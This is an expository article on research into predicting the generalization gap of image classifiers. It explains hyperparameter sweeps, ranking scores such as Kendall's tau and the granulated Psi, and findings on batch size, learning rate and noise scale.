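# Predicting how well image classifiers generalize across hyperparameter settings

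## The generalization gap and the attempt to predict it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixel values into a label through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, often a million or more. During training, an algorithm starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's answers agree with the labels on a collection of example pictures, the training set. The goal is a network that generalizes, meaning it also labels pictures outside the training set well.

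Hyperparameters are choices made before training that the algorithm does not adjust, such as the step size and the number of layers. Two networks with different hyperparameters can fit the same training set perfectly and still differ in accuracy by many percentage points on new pictures. For about a decade, researchers have looked for a quantity, computed from the trained network and its training data alone, that predicts this difference.

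### Training error, test error and the gap

The training error of a network is the share of training images that it labels wrongly. What matters in use is the probability that it mislabels a fresh image from the same source, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the true risk. Nobody can compute the true risk exactly, because nobody knows the full distribution of possible images. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled images, the test set, and take the share that the network gets wrong, its test error, as an estimate. The generalization gap is the difference between the two:

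generalization gap = test error − training error

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, report two networks with the same architecture, a small version of Google's Inception network, that both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. The one trained on randomly cropped images labelled 89.31% of the test images correctly, and the one trained without cropping labelled 85.75% correctly. Their generalization gaps were therefore 10.69 and 14.25 percentage points, a difference that could not be predicted from training error, which was zero for both. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, mention larger differences, of up to 20% in test accuracy, between networks that had the same architecture, regularization and 100% training accuracy and differed only in optimizer, learning rate or batch size.

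A classifier can have a small gap and still perform badly. A network that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training and test sets, so its gap is about zero. Studies of the gap mostly avoid this problem by training every network until it fits the training set almost completely, which makes the gap nearly equal to the test error. Some studies, including *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compute the gap from loss instead of error. Loss is the continuous penalty that training reduces, and it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The two versions of the gap can differ because a network that becomes more confident in its existing mistakes has a higher test loss but the same test error.

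### Datasets and networks

CIFAR-10, the dataset in the Inception example, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, which makes it harder. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains small colour images of digits from house fronts. All three are small enough for a research group to train thousands of networks on them. ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, is closer to practical use, but training on it takes much more computation.

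Nearly all the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears, whereas a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every link to the previous layer. Residual networks, or ResNets, are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Many networks, with or without shortcuts, use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's responses to a common mean and spread within each small group of training images. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their Inception network, trained without cropping or weight decay, test accuracy fell from 85.75% to 82.00%.

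### The eight hyperparameters

The usual training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step it takes a few training images, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on those images rises fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The *learning rate* sets the size of the step. The *batch size* is the number of images used to compute each gradient, and smaller batches give noisier steps. The *optimizer* is the rule for turning gradients into steps. SGD with momentum adds a running average of earlier steps, while Adam and RMSProp scale the step separately for each weight according to its recent gradients.

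*Weight decay* shrinks all weights slightly towards zero at each step; in plain SGD this is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of their squares. *Dropout* sets each output of a layer to zero with a fixed probability during training. *Augmentation* adds altered copies of the training images, such as crops, mirror images or copies with changed brightness, and keeps the original labels. People usually call all three regularizers, meaning methods for limiting overfitting, which is fitting the training set at the expense of performance on new images.

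*Depth* is the number of layers, and *width* is the number of units or channels in each layer.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained networks with batches of 32, 64 or 128 images, dropout probabilities of 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers, each 192, 384 or 768 channels wide. Their learning rates for SGD with momentum ran from 0.01 to 0.1. A practitioner might well choose settings like these.

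### Why counting parameters fails

Only depth and width change the number of weights, and that number was once the natural candidate for predicting the gap. According to statistical learning theory, a more flexible class of functions can fit more of the chance patterns in a training set, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the network has learned patterns that hold for new data. Theorists call this flexibility capacity, and the standard bounds on it for neural networks grow with the number of weights.

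Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*) trained networks with a single hidden layer of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as more units were added, although the old reasoning implied that it should rise because the extra units could not improve the fit.

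A random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues made the difficulty widely known. They replaced every training label with a random one, which destroyed any relation between image and label, and retrained the same architectures with the same hyperparameters. The CIFAR-10 results below are for five networks trained without augmentation or weight decay, all of which reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

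| Network | Parameters | Gap, true labels (points) | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25 | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception, no batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 18.00 | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.93 | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61 | 100% | 10.48% |
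| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49 | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The Inception architecture has a generalization gap of about 14 points when trained on true labels and about 90 points when trained on random ones. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Even among networks trained on true labels, the gaps range from 14 to 49 points although the parameter counts are similar, and the network with the fewest parameters has the largest gap.

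The random-label results are also evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express, since training fitted arbitrary labellings without any change of settings. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, again without any tuning for the task. Regularizers do not explain the network's generalization either. With all of them off, ImageNet test accuracy on true labels fell substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but remained far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

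Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment contradicts no theorem, because the classical results give a guarantee when capacity is small and leave open what happens when it is large. Parameter count also differs from capacity. Their example is the family of curves sin(α*x*), which has one parameter but infinite capacity in the standard sense, because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate as fast as one likes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) goes further and argues that nothing needed rethinking. A high-order polynomial with a stronger penalty on its higher terms can also fit pure noise and still describe structured data well, and decades-old bounds cover such cases because they depend on which solutions a method prefers, not on everything it could express. Both objections seem right about theory in general, but neither shows that parameter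 count predicts the gap. When Jiang and colleagues varied depth and width in their sweep, the networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps.

### What a measure is for

Researchers instead want a generalization measure, also called a complexity measure, which is a number computed without test data that should be low when the gap is small and high when the gap is large. Jiang and colleagues allow it to depend on the trained weights, the optimizer and the training data, but not on a validation set. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, listed what a good measure should do. It should be much lower after training on true labels than on random ones, fall as extra hidden units improve generalization, and track differences in generalization among networks that all have zero training error but come from different training choices.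 Studies that vary hyperparameters test measures against the last requirement on a large scale.

A test set gives a classifier's error directly, and far more precisely than any known measure can predict it. With 10,000 test images and an error near 14%, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 0.35 percentage points. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) accepts that a held-out estimate is sharp but calls it "essentially silent" when considered as a theory. The estimate applies to one set of weights and one source of data, and does not explain why the error is what it is or predict how doubling the batch size would change it. A measure is based on a hypothesis about the reason. For example, if small weights make networks generalize, the size of the weights should track the gap across many networks, and an experiment can show that it does not.

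Measures that predict generalization also have practical uses. Jiang and colleagues, who ran a public competition to find better measures, suggested that automated searches for new architectures could use them instead of a validation set. This would help when labelled images are scarce, because every image held back for testing is one fewer for training, and sometimes there are no fresh labelled images at all. A measure that training can minimize directly might also serve as a new regularizer, but whether it works as one is a poor test of whether it explains generalization. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which penalizes the size of the weights. It often improves test performance, yet the size of the weights is not always a reliable guide to which finished networks generalize better.

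### Guarantee, ranking and cause

People who propose measures have had at least three different aims, and success at one of them does not carry over to the others.

The most demanding in numerical terms is a guarantee: a statement that, with high probability, the true error is no more than some figure. One of the simplest, in Wilson's account, applies if one writes down in advance a code that assigns every possible network a string of bits. For a network whose string has *b* bits, trained on *n* images, with probability at least 1 − δ,

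true error ≤ training error + √[(*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

If each weight of the small Inception network is stored in 32 bits, *b* is about 53 million. With *n* at 50,000, the bound limits the error only to about 1,900%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. Bringing the added term down to 16.6% at 95% confidence would require describing the whole network in about 4,000 bits. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters, obtained by combining heavy compression with sharper bounds. Most published bounds remain vacuous for networks of practical size. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) also proves that when networks have more parameters than they need to fit the data, no bound can be close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions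 at once.

Ranking is a less demanding goal, which requires only that for any two trained networks, the one with the higher measure should have the larger gap. The absolute size of the measure doesn't matter, so bounds of 1,900% and 2,000% can still rank two networks correctly if the network with the larger gap has the 2,000% bound. Most of the large experiments test ranking, usually with rank statistics.

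A measure can rank classifiers correctly by their generalization gap without influencing the gap. For example, if a lower learning rate raises both the gap and the measure, the measure will follow the gap across learning rates even if it has no effect on it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A valid bound on its error depends on the length of its weight vector. Doubling all the weights after training worsens the bound but leaves the boundary and every prediction unchanged. The length reflects how the data and the training rule interacted, and does not itself cause the error. A causal explanation would have to hold under such interventions. Many researchers would most like to have one, but it is much harder to establish than a ranking.

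Four views of where to look for a good measure have shaped later work. The first is that a network should generalize well if its weights are small, by some suitable norm, and its training examples lie far from the boundaries between classes (wide margins). The second is that it should generalize well if its training loss barely rises when the weights change slightly, a property called flatness. Researchers who take the third view study the network's representations, which are the patterns of activity that images produce in its layers. They check, for instance, whether the network separates groups of similar images that share a label. The fourth view is sceptical. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, because small changes to training that hardly affect test error can change the measures drastically.

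## How sweeps separate the effects of hyperparameters

To test whether a measure ranks networks by their generalization gaps, researchers need a sweep, a set of networks trained with systematically varied hyperparameters. The result depends heavily on which networks are in the set.

### Confounding

Confounding occurs when a hyperparameter affects both the measure and the gap. If deeper networks have smaller gaps, for example, even a trivial quantity such as 1 divided by the number of layers will correlate with the gap. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with the case researchers hope for, in which depth changes the measure, which in turn changes the gap. If only depth varies, both cases can produce the same data.

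The usual way to remove confounding is to set the suspected cause directly, as researchers do when they assign doses at random in a drug trial. They can't set a network's sharpness or margin directly, because it results from training. They can add the measure to the loss as a penalty, which is the closest substitute, but Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why it would prove little if this failed to improve generalization. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimize, and SGD may already keep the measure low, in which case an explicit penalty would add nothing even if the measure mattered. Jiang and colleagues instead varied many hyperparameters and scored each measure in ways that hold some of them fixed.

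### A full grid of seven hyperparameters

Their sweep covers every hyperparameter introduced above except augmentation, with three values for each of the seven. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They ran the whole sweep five times and once more on SVHN, training more than 10,000 networks in total. In a full grid, each value of a hyperparameter occurs in 729 networks, once with each combination of the other six. If the 729 deepest networks have a smaller average gap than the 729 shallowest, learning rate cannot be the reason, because both groups contain the same mix of learning rates.

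The networks are variants of Network-in-Network, a convolutional design that stacks identical blocks. Each block starts with a 3 by 3 convolution that halves the height and width of the image. Two more convolutions then mix the channels at each position, and a dropout layer ends the block.

A full grid varies the settings independently, but changing one setting can also change other parts of the network or its training. The optimizer is the clearest example, because Jiang and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each one. The rates for Adam and RMSProp run from 0.0001 to 0.001, a hundredth of those for SGD, so comparing SGD with Adam at the "middle" learning rate also compares a rate of 0.032 with one of 0.00032. Batch size affects how much of the training happens before the learning rate drops. With SGD and Adam, the rate drops tenfold after 60,000 steps whatever the batch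 size, which is about 38 passes through the training set with batches of 32 and about 154 with batches of 128. Deeper networks also have more dropout layers, with eight in an eight-block network and two in a two-block network.

### Why training stops at a fixed loss

Each network trains until its cross-entropy on the training images falls to 0.01. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the average of −ln(*p*) over the images, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At 0.01, *p* is typically about 99%.

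Jiang and colleagues also considered training every network for the same number of epochs, or passes through the training set. They noticed that some networks optimize faster than others and end up fitting the data more closely, and that the final cross-entropy can then predict the generalization gap very well by itself. Any measure that tracked the training loss would have looked successful for the same reason. They rejected training error as a stopping rule because it fluctuates more during training and can't distinguish networks once it reaches zero.

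The stopping rule works only approximately. Computing the loss on all 50,000 images after every step would take too much computation, so it was estimated from 100 random batches. The final losses were spread around 0.01 with a long tail, and these small differences still correlated weakly with the generalization gap.

Differences in final loss don't always distort a sweep's results. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained fully connected networks for about 524,000 steps each and kept those with 100% training accuracy. The networks' final losses differed by many orders of magnitude but correlated poorly with generalization, and the best network had a far higher loss than many worse ones. The distortion may be most serious when training is too short for some networks to finish.

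Stopping at a fixed loss also has a drawback, because the length of training then varies. If a network with a low learning rate needs more steps to reach 0.01, the measured effect of the learning rate includes the effect of the extra steps. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, a study of classifiers on corrupted images, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compromised. They trained every network for 100 epochs and, when they tested measures as tools for choosing a network, kept only the networks with a cross-entropy of at most 0.01. They acknowledge that they did not fix this threshold in advance. The filter also narrowed the range of cross-entropy, which was one of the measures under test.

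Jiang and colleagues left out augmentation mainly because of the stopping rule. Networks trained on altered copies of the images often could not reach a training loss of 0.01. They also generalized consistently better than the others, so a measure could have ranked many pairs correctly just by tracking the augmented network's higher training loss. Keeping only the augmented networks that reached 0.01 would have greatly reduced the range of settings to study. Every network in the sweep also uses batch normalization, because many would not have reached the threshold reliably without it.

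### Kendall's tau and the granulated score

To compare two rankings of *n* networks, one can go through all the pairs and count how often the rankings agree. With μ for the measure and *g* for the gap, Kendall's tau is

tau = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] × sum over all pairs *i*, *j* of sign(μᵢ − μⱼ) × sign(*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)

The sign is 1 for a positive difference, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. Each pair adds 1 to the sum if the measure orders it correctly and subtracts 1 if the measure orders it wrongly. The factor in front divides the sum by the number of pairs.

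A small invented sweep shows why tau alone is not enough. It has two depths and three batch sizes, with these generalization gaps:

| | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Four blocks | 14% | 16% | 18% |

One example is a measure that depends only on depth and is higher for two blocks than for four. Of the 15 pairs, nine combine a shallow network with a deep one, and the measure orders all nine correctly. The other six pairs have equal depth, so the measure ties and they add nothing to tau. Tau is therefore 9/15 = 0.6, which is fairly high even though the measure cannot predict the effect of batch size.

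Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed the granulated Kendall score, Psi. It uses only groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter *h*:

ψ(*h*) = average of tau over all groups of networks that differ only in *h*

Psi = average of ψ(*h*) over all hyperparameters

In the invented sweep, ψ is 1 for depth and 0 for batch size, so Psi is 0.5. The difference between tau and Psi grows if the measure still separates the two depths but is wrong about every change of batch size. Tau is then (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2, which is still positive, but ψ is 1 for depth and −1 for batch size, so Psi is 0.

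With seven hyperparameters, a measure that depends on only one of them can reach a Psi of at most 1/7, or about 0.14. In the real sweep, a measure that captured depth perfectly and ranked networks of equal depth at random would get a tau of 0.362 but a Psi of only 0.11. By tau alone, it would have ranked among the better measures in the study.

Small differences in the definition affect the score when the grid is uneven. Nakai and colleagues average tau over all groups, without first averaging within each hyperparameter. The invented sweep has three groups in which only depth varies and two in which only batch size varies, so the depth-only measure would score 3/5 = 0.6 by their formula and 0.5 by the original one.

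Psi also leaves out most of the data. In the 2,187-network grid, only 15,309 of about 2.4 million pairs differ in exactly one hyperparameter. Real networks that someone has to choose between often differ in several, and a measure can do tolerably on single changes but badly on combinations. One norm-based measure in the sweep had a Psi of 0.154 and a tau of 0.078.

Pairs that differ in one setting also tend to have similar gaps, which makes them hard to order. Jiang and colleagues tested an artificial measure, made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (two percentage points) to the true gap. Its tau is 0.714 but its Psi is only 0.487, so a Psi of 0.5 is a strong result.

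When two networks have nearly equal gaps, it is uncertain which gap is larger, because each is estimated from 10,000 test images. Dziugaite and colleagues criticized Psi for counting such pairs. In their own sweep of 1,000 settings with ten random starts each, they discarded pairs whose gaps were too close to order with confidence, which their formula puts at less than about two points apart. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different width, only 328 had enough usable pairs left. Without such a filter, ψ for width is mostly noise and will be near zero even for a good measure.

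### The conditional mutual information score

The second score that Jiang and colleagues introduced is meant to address confounding more directly. It uses the principle, from Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl's inductive causation algorithm, that two variables are directly linked only if they remain related no matter which other variables are held fixed. If a measure doesn't help predict the gap once the depth is known, depth probably explained the correlation.

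For a pair of networks, let *V*μ record which of the two has the higher measure, and *V*g which has the larger gap. Let *S* be a set of hyperparameters, and *u* the values that the pair has for them. The conditional mutual information is

I(*V*μ, *V*g | *S*) = Σ p(*u*) Σ p(*V*μ, *V*g | *u*) × log { p(*V*μ, *V*g | *u*) / [p(*V*μ | *u*) × p(*V*g | *u*)] }

The outer sum runs over the values *u*, the inner one over the four possible combinations of *V*μ and *V*g. If the two are independent for a given *u*, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the term vanishes. Dividing I by the conditional entropy H(*V*g | *S*), the uncertainty about the order of the gaps that remains when *S* is known, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

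K(μ) = minimum over *S* of I(*V*μ, *V*g | *S*) / H(*V*g | *S*)

In the invented sweep, the depth-only measure orders 80% of the pairs correctly if coin tosses break its ties. Its score is therefore 0.28 with *S* empty. With *S* = {depth}, the measure adds only random tie-breaking to the information in the depths, so its score falls to 0, and so does K. In the real sweep, the parameter count has a K of 0, as expected, because depth and width together determine it.

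Unlike Psi, K ignores direction. A measure that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because its predictions can be reversed. Some norm-based measures that ranked the networks largely backwards have among the highest K scores in the study.

The restriction to two hyperparameters is more serious. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two because larger sets would have taken too much computation. Fixing all seven is impossible in principle, because the settings then determine which network has the larger gap and no uncertainty is left to explain. Dziugaite and colleagues object that if three or more hyperparameters act as confounders, holding two of them fixed leaves at least one free to produce a correlation. For example, a formula that added up rough estimates of the effects of depth, dropout and learning rate would stay informative no matter which two were fixed, so it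 would get a K above zero without using the trained weights.

Psi has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues took the common rule of thumb for each hyperparameter, such as that more dropout means a smaller gap, and computed how well it ranked the networks when only that hyperparameter varied. The seven scores in their main results average 0.59, so a lookup table combining the seven rules would have beaten all of the more than 40 measures in the study, the best of which reached 0.516. (An appendix prints the batch-size score with the opposite sign, which lowers the average to 0.40.) A high Psi shows that a measure responds to many hyperparameters in the right direction, but it is weak evidence that the measure explains why the gap changes. Jiang and colleagues call the score only a small step towards a causal account.

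### A partial grid and a random sample

Full grids grow quickly with each added hyperparameter. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, varied all eight, including augmentation, but trained only 192 networks for each of two datasets and 144 for a third. They kept the number down by tying some hyperparameters together:

| Hyperparameters | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
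| Learning rate and weight decay | Three learning rates without weight decay; one of them also with weight decay of 0.00004 | 4 |
| Batch size | 100 or 300 | 2 |
| Optimizer | SGD or Adam | 2 |
| Dropout and augmentation | Dropout of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 without augmentation; augmentation without dropout | 4 |
| Depth and width | Base size; 1.5 times as wide; 1.5 times as deep | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 192 combinations, a third of the 576 in a full grid of the same values. The sweep deliberately excludes the rest. Earlier work had found that weight decay and learning rate interact, so the sweep includes weight decay only at the highest learning rate. Dropout has much less effect when augmentation is on, and networks that were both deeper and wider would have slowed the experiments.

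The paper lists learning rates of 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, but it pairs weight decay with 0.1 and describes that as the highest rate. The middle value was probably 0.032, as in the grid of Jiang and colleagues, though Carbonnelle's doctoral thesis, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), also gives 0.32.

This design gives a score for each of the eight hyperparameters, but each score applies only under particular conditions. For example, it shows the effect of weight decay at one learning rate, but not whether the effect differs at others. It also gives no information about dropout combined with augmentation, or about networks that are both deep and wide. Some scores are also based on few comparisons. Only 48 pairs in a set of 192 differ in weight decay alone, so changing one pair from right to wrong lowers ψ by about 0.04.

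In a network with batch normalization, weight decay acts partly as an increase in the learning rate. Shrinking the weights of a normalized layer leaves its output almost unchanged but makes each later step larger relative to the weights. A full grid would show how the effect of weight decay varies with the learning rate, but no choice of combinations can completely separate their effects.

Novak and colleagues instead drew settings at random from a very large space. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks with widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, five optimizers, three learning rates, two batch sizes and four scales for the initial weights. They also varied the activation function and used both true and random labels. A full grid of these values on their two datasets, with eight random starts per setting, would have needed about 1.9 million networks.

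Random sampling covers many more values than a grid can, but it leaves few groups of networks that differ in only one setting. In their main analysis, Novak and colleagues compared all the networks that fitted the training set at once, and in such a comparison a measure can succeed by reflecting size or any other single influence. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting, such as whether the labels were true or random. This is close to computing ψ for a single hyperparameter.

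Their sample was not uniformly random either, because they favored small networks to save computation. The few networks of width 65,536 all had a depth of 2, so a raw comparison of wide with narrow networks partly compares shallow with deep ones. Based on smaller experiments in which they trained every combination, they believed that the uneven sampling did not bias their findings. They did not vary dropout or weight decay as part of the search space, so the sample can't be used to judge whether a measure tracks the effects of either.

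### Networks that do not converge

All these studies discard or avoid networks that fail to fit the training data. The share is usually small. It was under 5% for Jiang and colleagues, and Dziugaite and colleagues dropped 300 of 10,000 runs. But whether a network converges depends partly on its hyperparameters. In their third set, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained VGG, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Dropout of 0.4 prevented a good fit, so they removed all 48 settings that used it. The scores for dropout in that set therefore compare only 0 and 0.2.

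Losing only some of the networks with a given setting can do more subtle damage. If strong dropout stopped narrow networks from converging but not wide ones, the remaining networks with strong dropout would be wider than average, and dropout and width would no longer vary independently, as they did in the full grid. This affects psi less than tau, because psi still compares only networks that match in everything else. But its average would reflect the effect of strong dropout only in wide networks.

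The filter also limits what the results apply to. Regularizers often trade some accuracy on the training images for better accuracy on new ones, and a sweep that keeps only near-perfect fits leaves out the settings where this trade is largest. Augmentation is the main example, and Novak and colleagues exempted it from their requirement of 100% training accuracy because few augmented networks could meet it. They checked instead that every augmented network had higher test accuracy than its counterpart without augmentation, so the smaller generalization gap could not have come from a worse fit alone.

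## Learning rate, batch size, optimizer and weight decay

The learning rate, batch size, optimizer and weight decay affect how a network's weights change during training, but not its architecture. Researchers have long disagreed about why these settings change the test error of networks that fit the training set equally well. Some think the noise in SGD steers training towards weights that generalize better. Others attribute most of the differences to unequal tuning, and expect them to vanish once every setting gets its own best learning rate and enough training time. This disagreement matters when interpreting a sweep, because a sweep usually changes one hyperparameter without retuning the rest.

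### The large-batch deficit

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, which is 5,000 images on CIFAR. They used Adam and let training run until the loss stopped improving. The four CIFAR networks gave these averages over five runs:

| Network | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, batch 5,000 | Gap, batch 256 (points) | Gap, batch 5,000 (points) |
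|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 19.85 | 22.40 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 10.75 | 12.73 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 49.98 | 53.43 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 36.02 | 41.76 |

Average training accuracy was above 99% in every case, so a poorer fit does not explain the lower test accuracy. Stopping earlier would not have helped either, since test accuracy did not peak and then decline. Keskar and colleagues attributed the lower test accuracy to the sharpness of the solutions that large batches reach. They and several later authors use "generalization gap" for the difference in test accuracy between small and large batches. We call this difference the large-batch deficit to distinguish it from the gap between training and test error.

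### The noise scale

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how much noise SGD adds. Let η be the learning rate, *N* the number of training images, *B* the batch size and *C* the loss summed over all *N* images. One step is then

change in weights = −(η/*N*) × (gradient of *C* + error)

The error is the difference between the true gradient and the estimate from one batch. It averages zero, and its variance is *N*(*N*/*B* − 1)*F*, where *F* describes how much the gradients of single images vary. The variance of the step is therefore

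(η/*N*)² × *N*(*N*/*B* − 1)*F* = η²(*N*/*B* − 1)*F*/*N*

Smith and Le then treat training as continuous motion downhill under a random force of strength *s*, with each step lasting a time of η/*N*. In that time the force produces a variance of (η/*N*)*sF*. Setting the two variances equal gives the noise scale:

*s* = η(*N*/*B* − 1) ≈ η*N*/*B*

With the full training set in every batch, *B* = *N* and the noise scale is zero. Momentum increases it, because each gradient goes on contributing to later steps. With a momentum coefficient of *m*, its total contribution is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) times as large, so

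*s* ≈ η*N* / [*B*(1 − *m*)]

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128 and momentum of 0.9, the noise scale is 0.1 × 50,000 / (128 × 0.1), or about 391. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged, while doubling only the batch size halves it to about 195. If these settings affect test accuracy only through the noise scale, doubling both should not change accuracy, but doubling the batch size alone might.

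Smith and Le checked this on a small network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, until the learning rate passed about 3 and every result got worse.

Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) ran a stricter test in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*. They searched for the best noise scale in two ways, by varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate and by varying the learning rate at a fixed batch size, with 20 random starts per setting. In networks without batch normalization, both searches produced nearly the same best noise scale and test accuracy. Learning rate and batch size therefore behaved as a single hyperparameter in these networks, at least when training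 was long and the learning rate was not too high.

Park and colleagues also found that wider networks tolerate more noise. Because the same amount of noise affects small weights more, they divided the noise scale by the square of the typical size of the initial weights. The best value of this normalized scale grew in proportion to width. Below the best value, narrow and wide networks trained at the same normalized scale had very similar test accuracy. The wider networks reached higher accuracy mainly because their accuracy kept rising as the noise increased.

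The derivation does not hold with batch normalization, because the gradient for one image then depends on the other images in its batch. Park and colleagues found that normalized residual networks still followed the trend with width, but the trend was much weaker in plain convolutional networks.

In the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, the ratio of learning rate to batch size varies by a factor of 40 among the networks trained with SGD. Psi counts learning rate and batch size as separate hyperparameters, but a measure that tracked only the noise scale, which depends on their ratio, could do well on both. It is uncertain how nearly equivalent the two hyperparameters are in this sweep, because all its networks use batch normalization.

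### What tuning removes

In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry were among the first to argue that batch size was not the real cause of the deficit. Using batches of 4,096, they first raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Then they computed batch normalization statistics over groups of 128 images instead of the whole batch, a method they called ghost batch normalization. Finally, they trained the large-batch network until it had taken as many steps as the small-batch one.

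| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | + learning rate | + ghost normalization | + equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The deficit for ResNet-44 was 6.7 points. The higher learning rate recovered 3.2 points, ghost normalization another 1.2, and the extra steps the rest. The extra steps brought the total up to that of small-batch training, which required 32 times as many passes through the data because each batch was 32 times as large.

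The square-root rule for scaling the learning rate η with the batch size *B* differs from the proportional rule that the noise scale implies. The variance of a single step is proportional to η²/*B*, so keeping it constant requires η to grow with √*B*. But a higher learning rate also moves the weights further per step, and the variance per unit of distance is proportional to η/*B*, which stays constant when η grows in proportion to *B*. The square-root rule holds the total noise constant over equal numbers of steps, while the proportional rule does so over equal numbers of epochs.

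In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) also argued for tuning, based on much larger experiments. They trained 168,160 models, including some language models, across 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm. For each batch size, they searched separately for the best learning rate and, with few exceptions, the best momentum, usually with 100 trials. They found no evidence that larger batches raise the error on new data.

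Shallue and colleagues traced many of the earlier disagreements about batch size to the training budget. On 50,000 images, 100 epochs amount to about 39,000 steps with batches of 128 but only about 1,200 with batches of 4,096. Small batches therefore have an advantage when the number of epochs is fixed. When the number of steps is fixed, large batches have the advantage because the model trains on more images. One study they re-examined was *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, in which Masters and Luschi (2018) argued for small batches. They had trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD for a fixed number of epochs, and test performance fell once batches exceeded 16 images. Shallue and colleagues confirmed that, with plain SGD, doubling the batch size beyond 16 no longer halved the number of steps needed. With tuned momentum, doubling kept halving the steps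 up to a batch size of 256.

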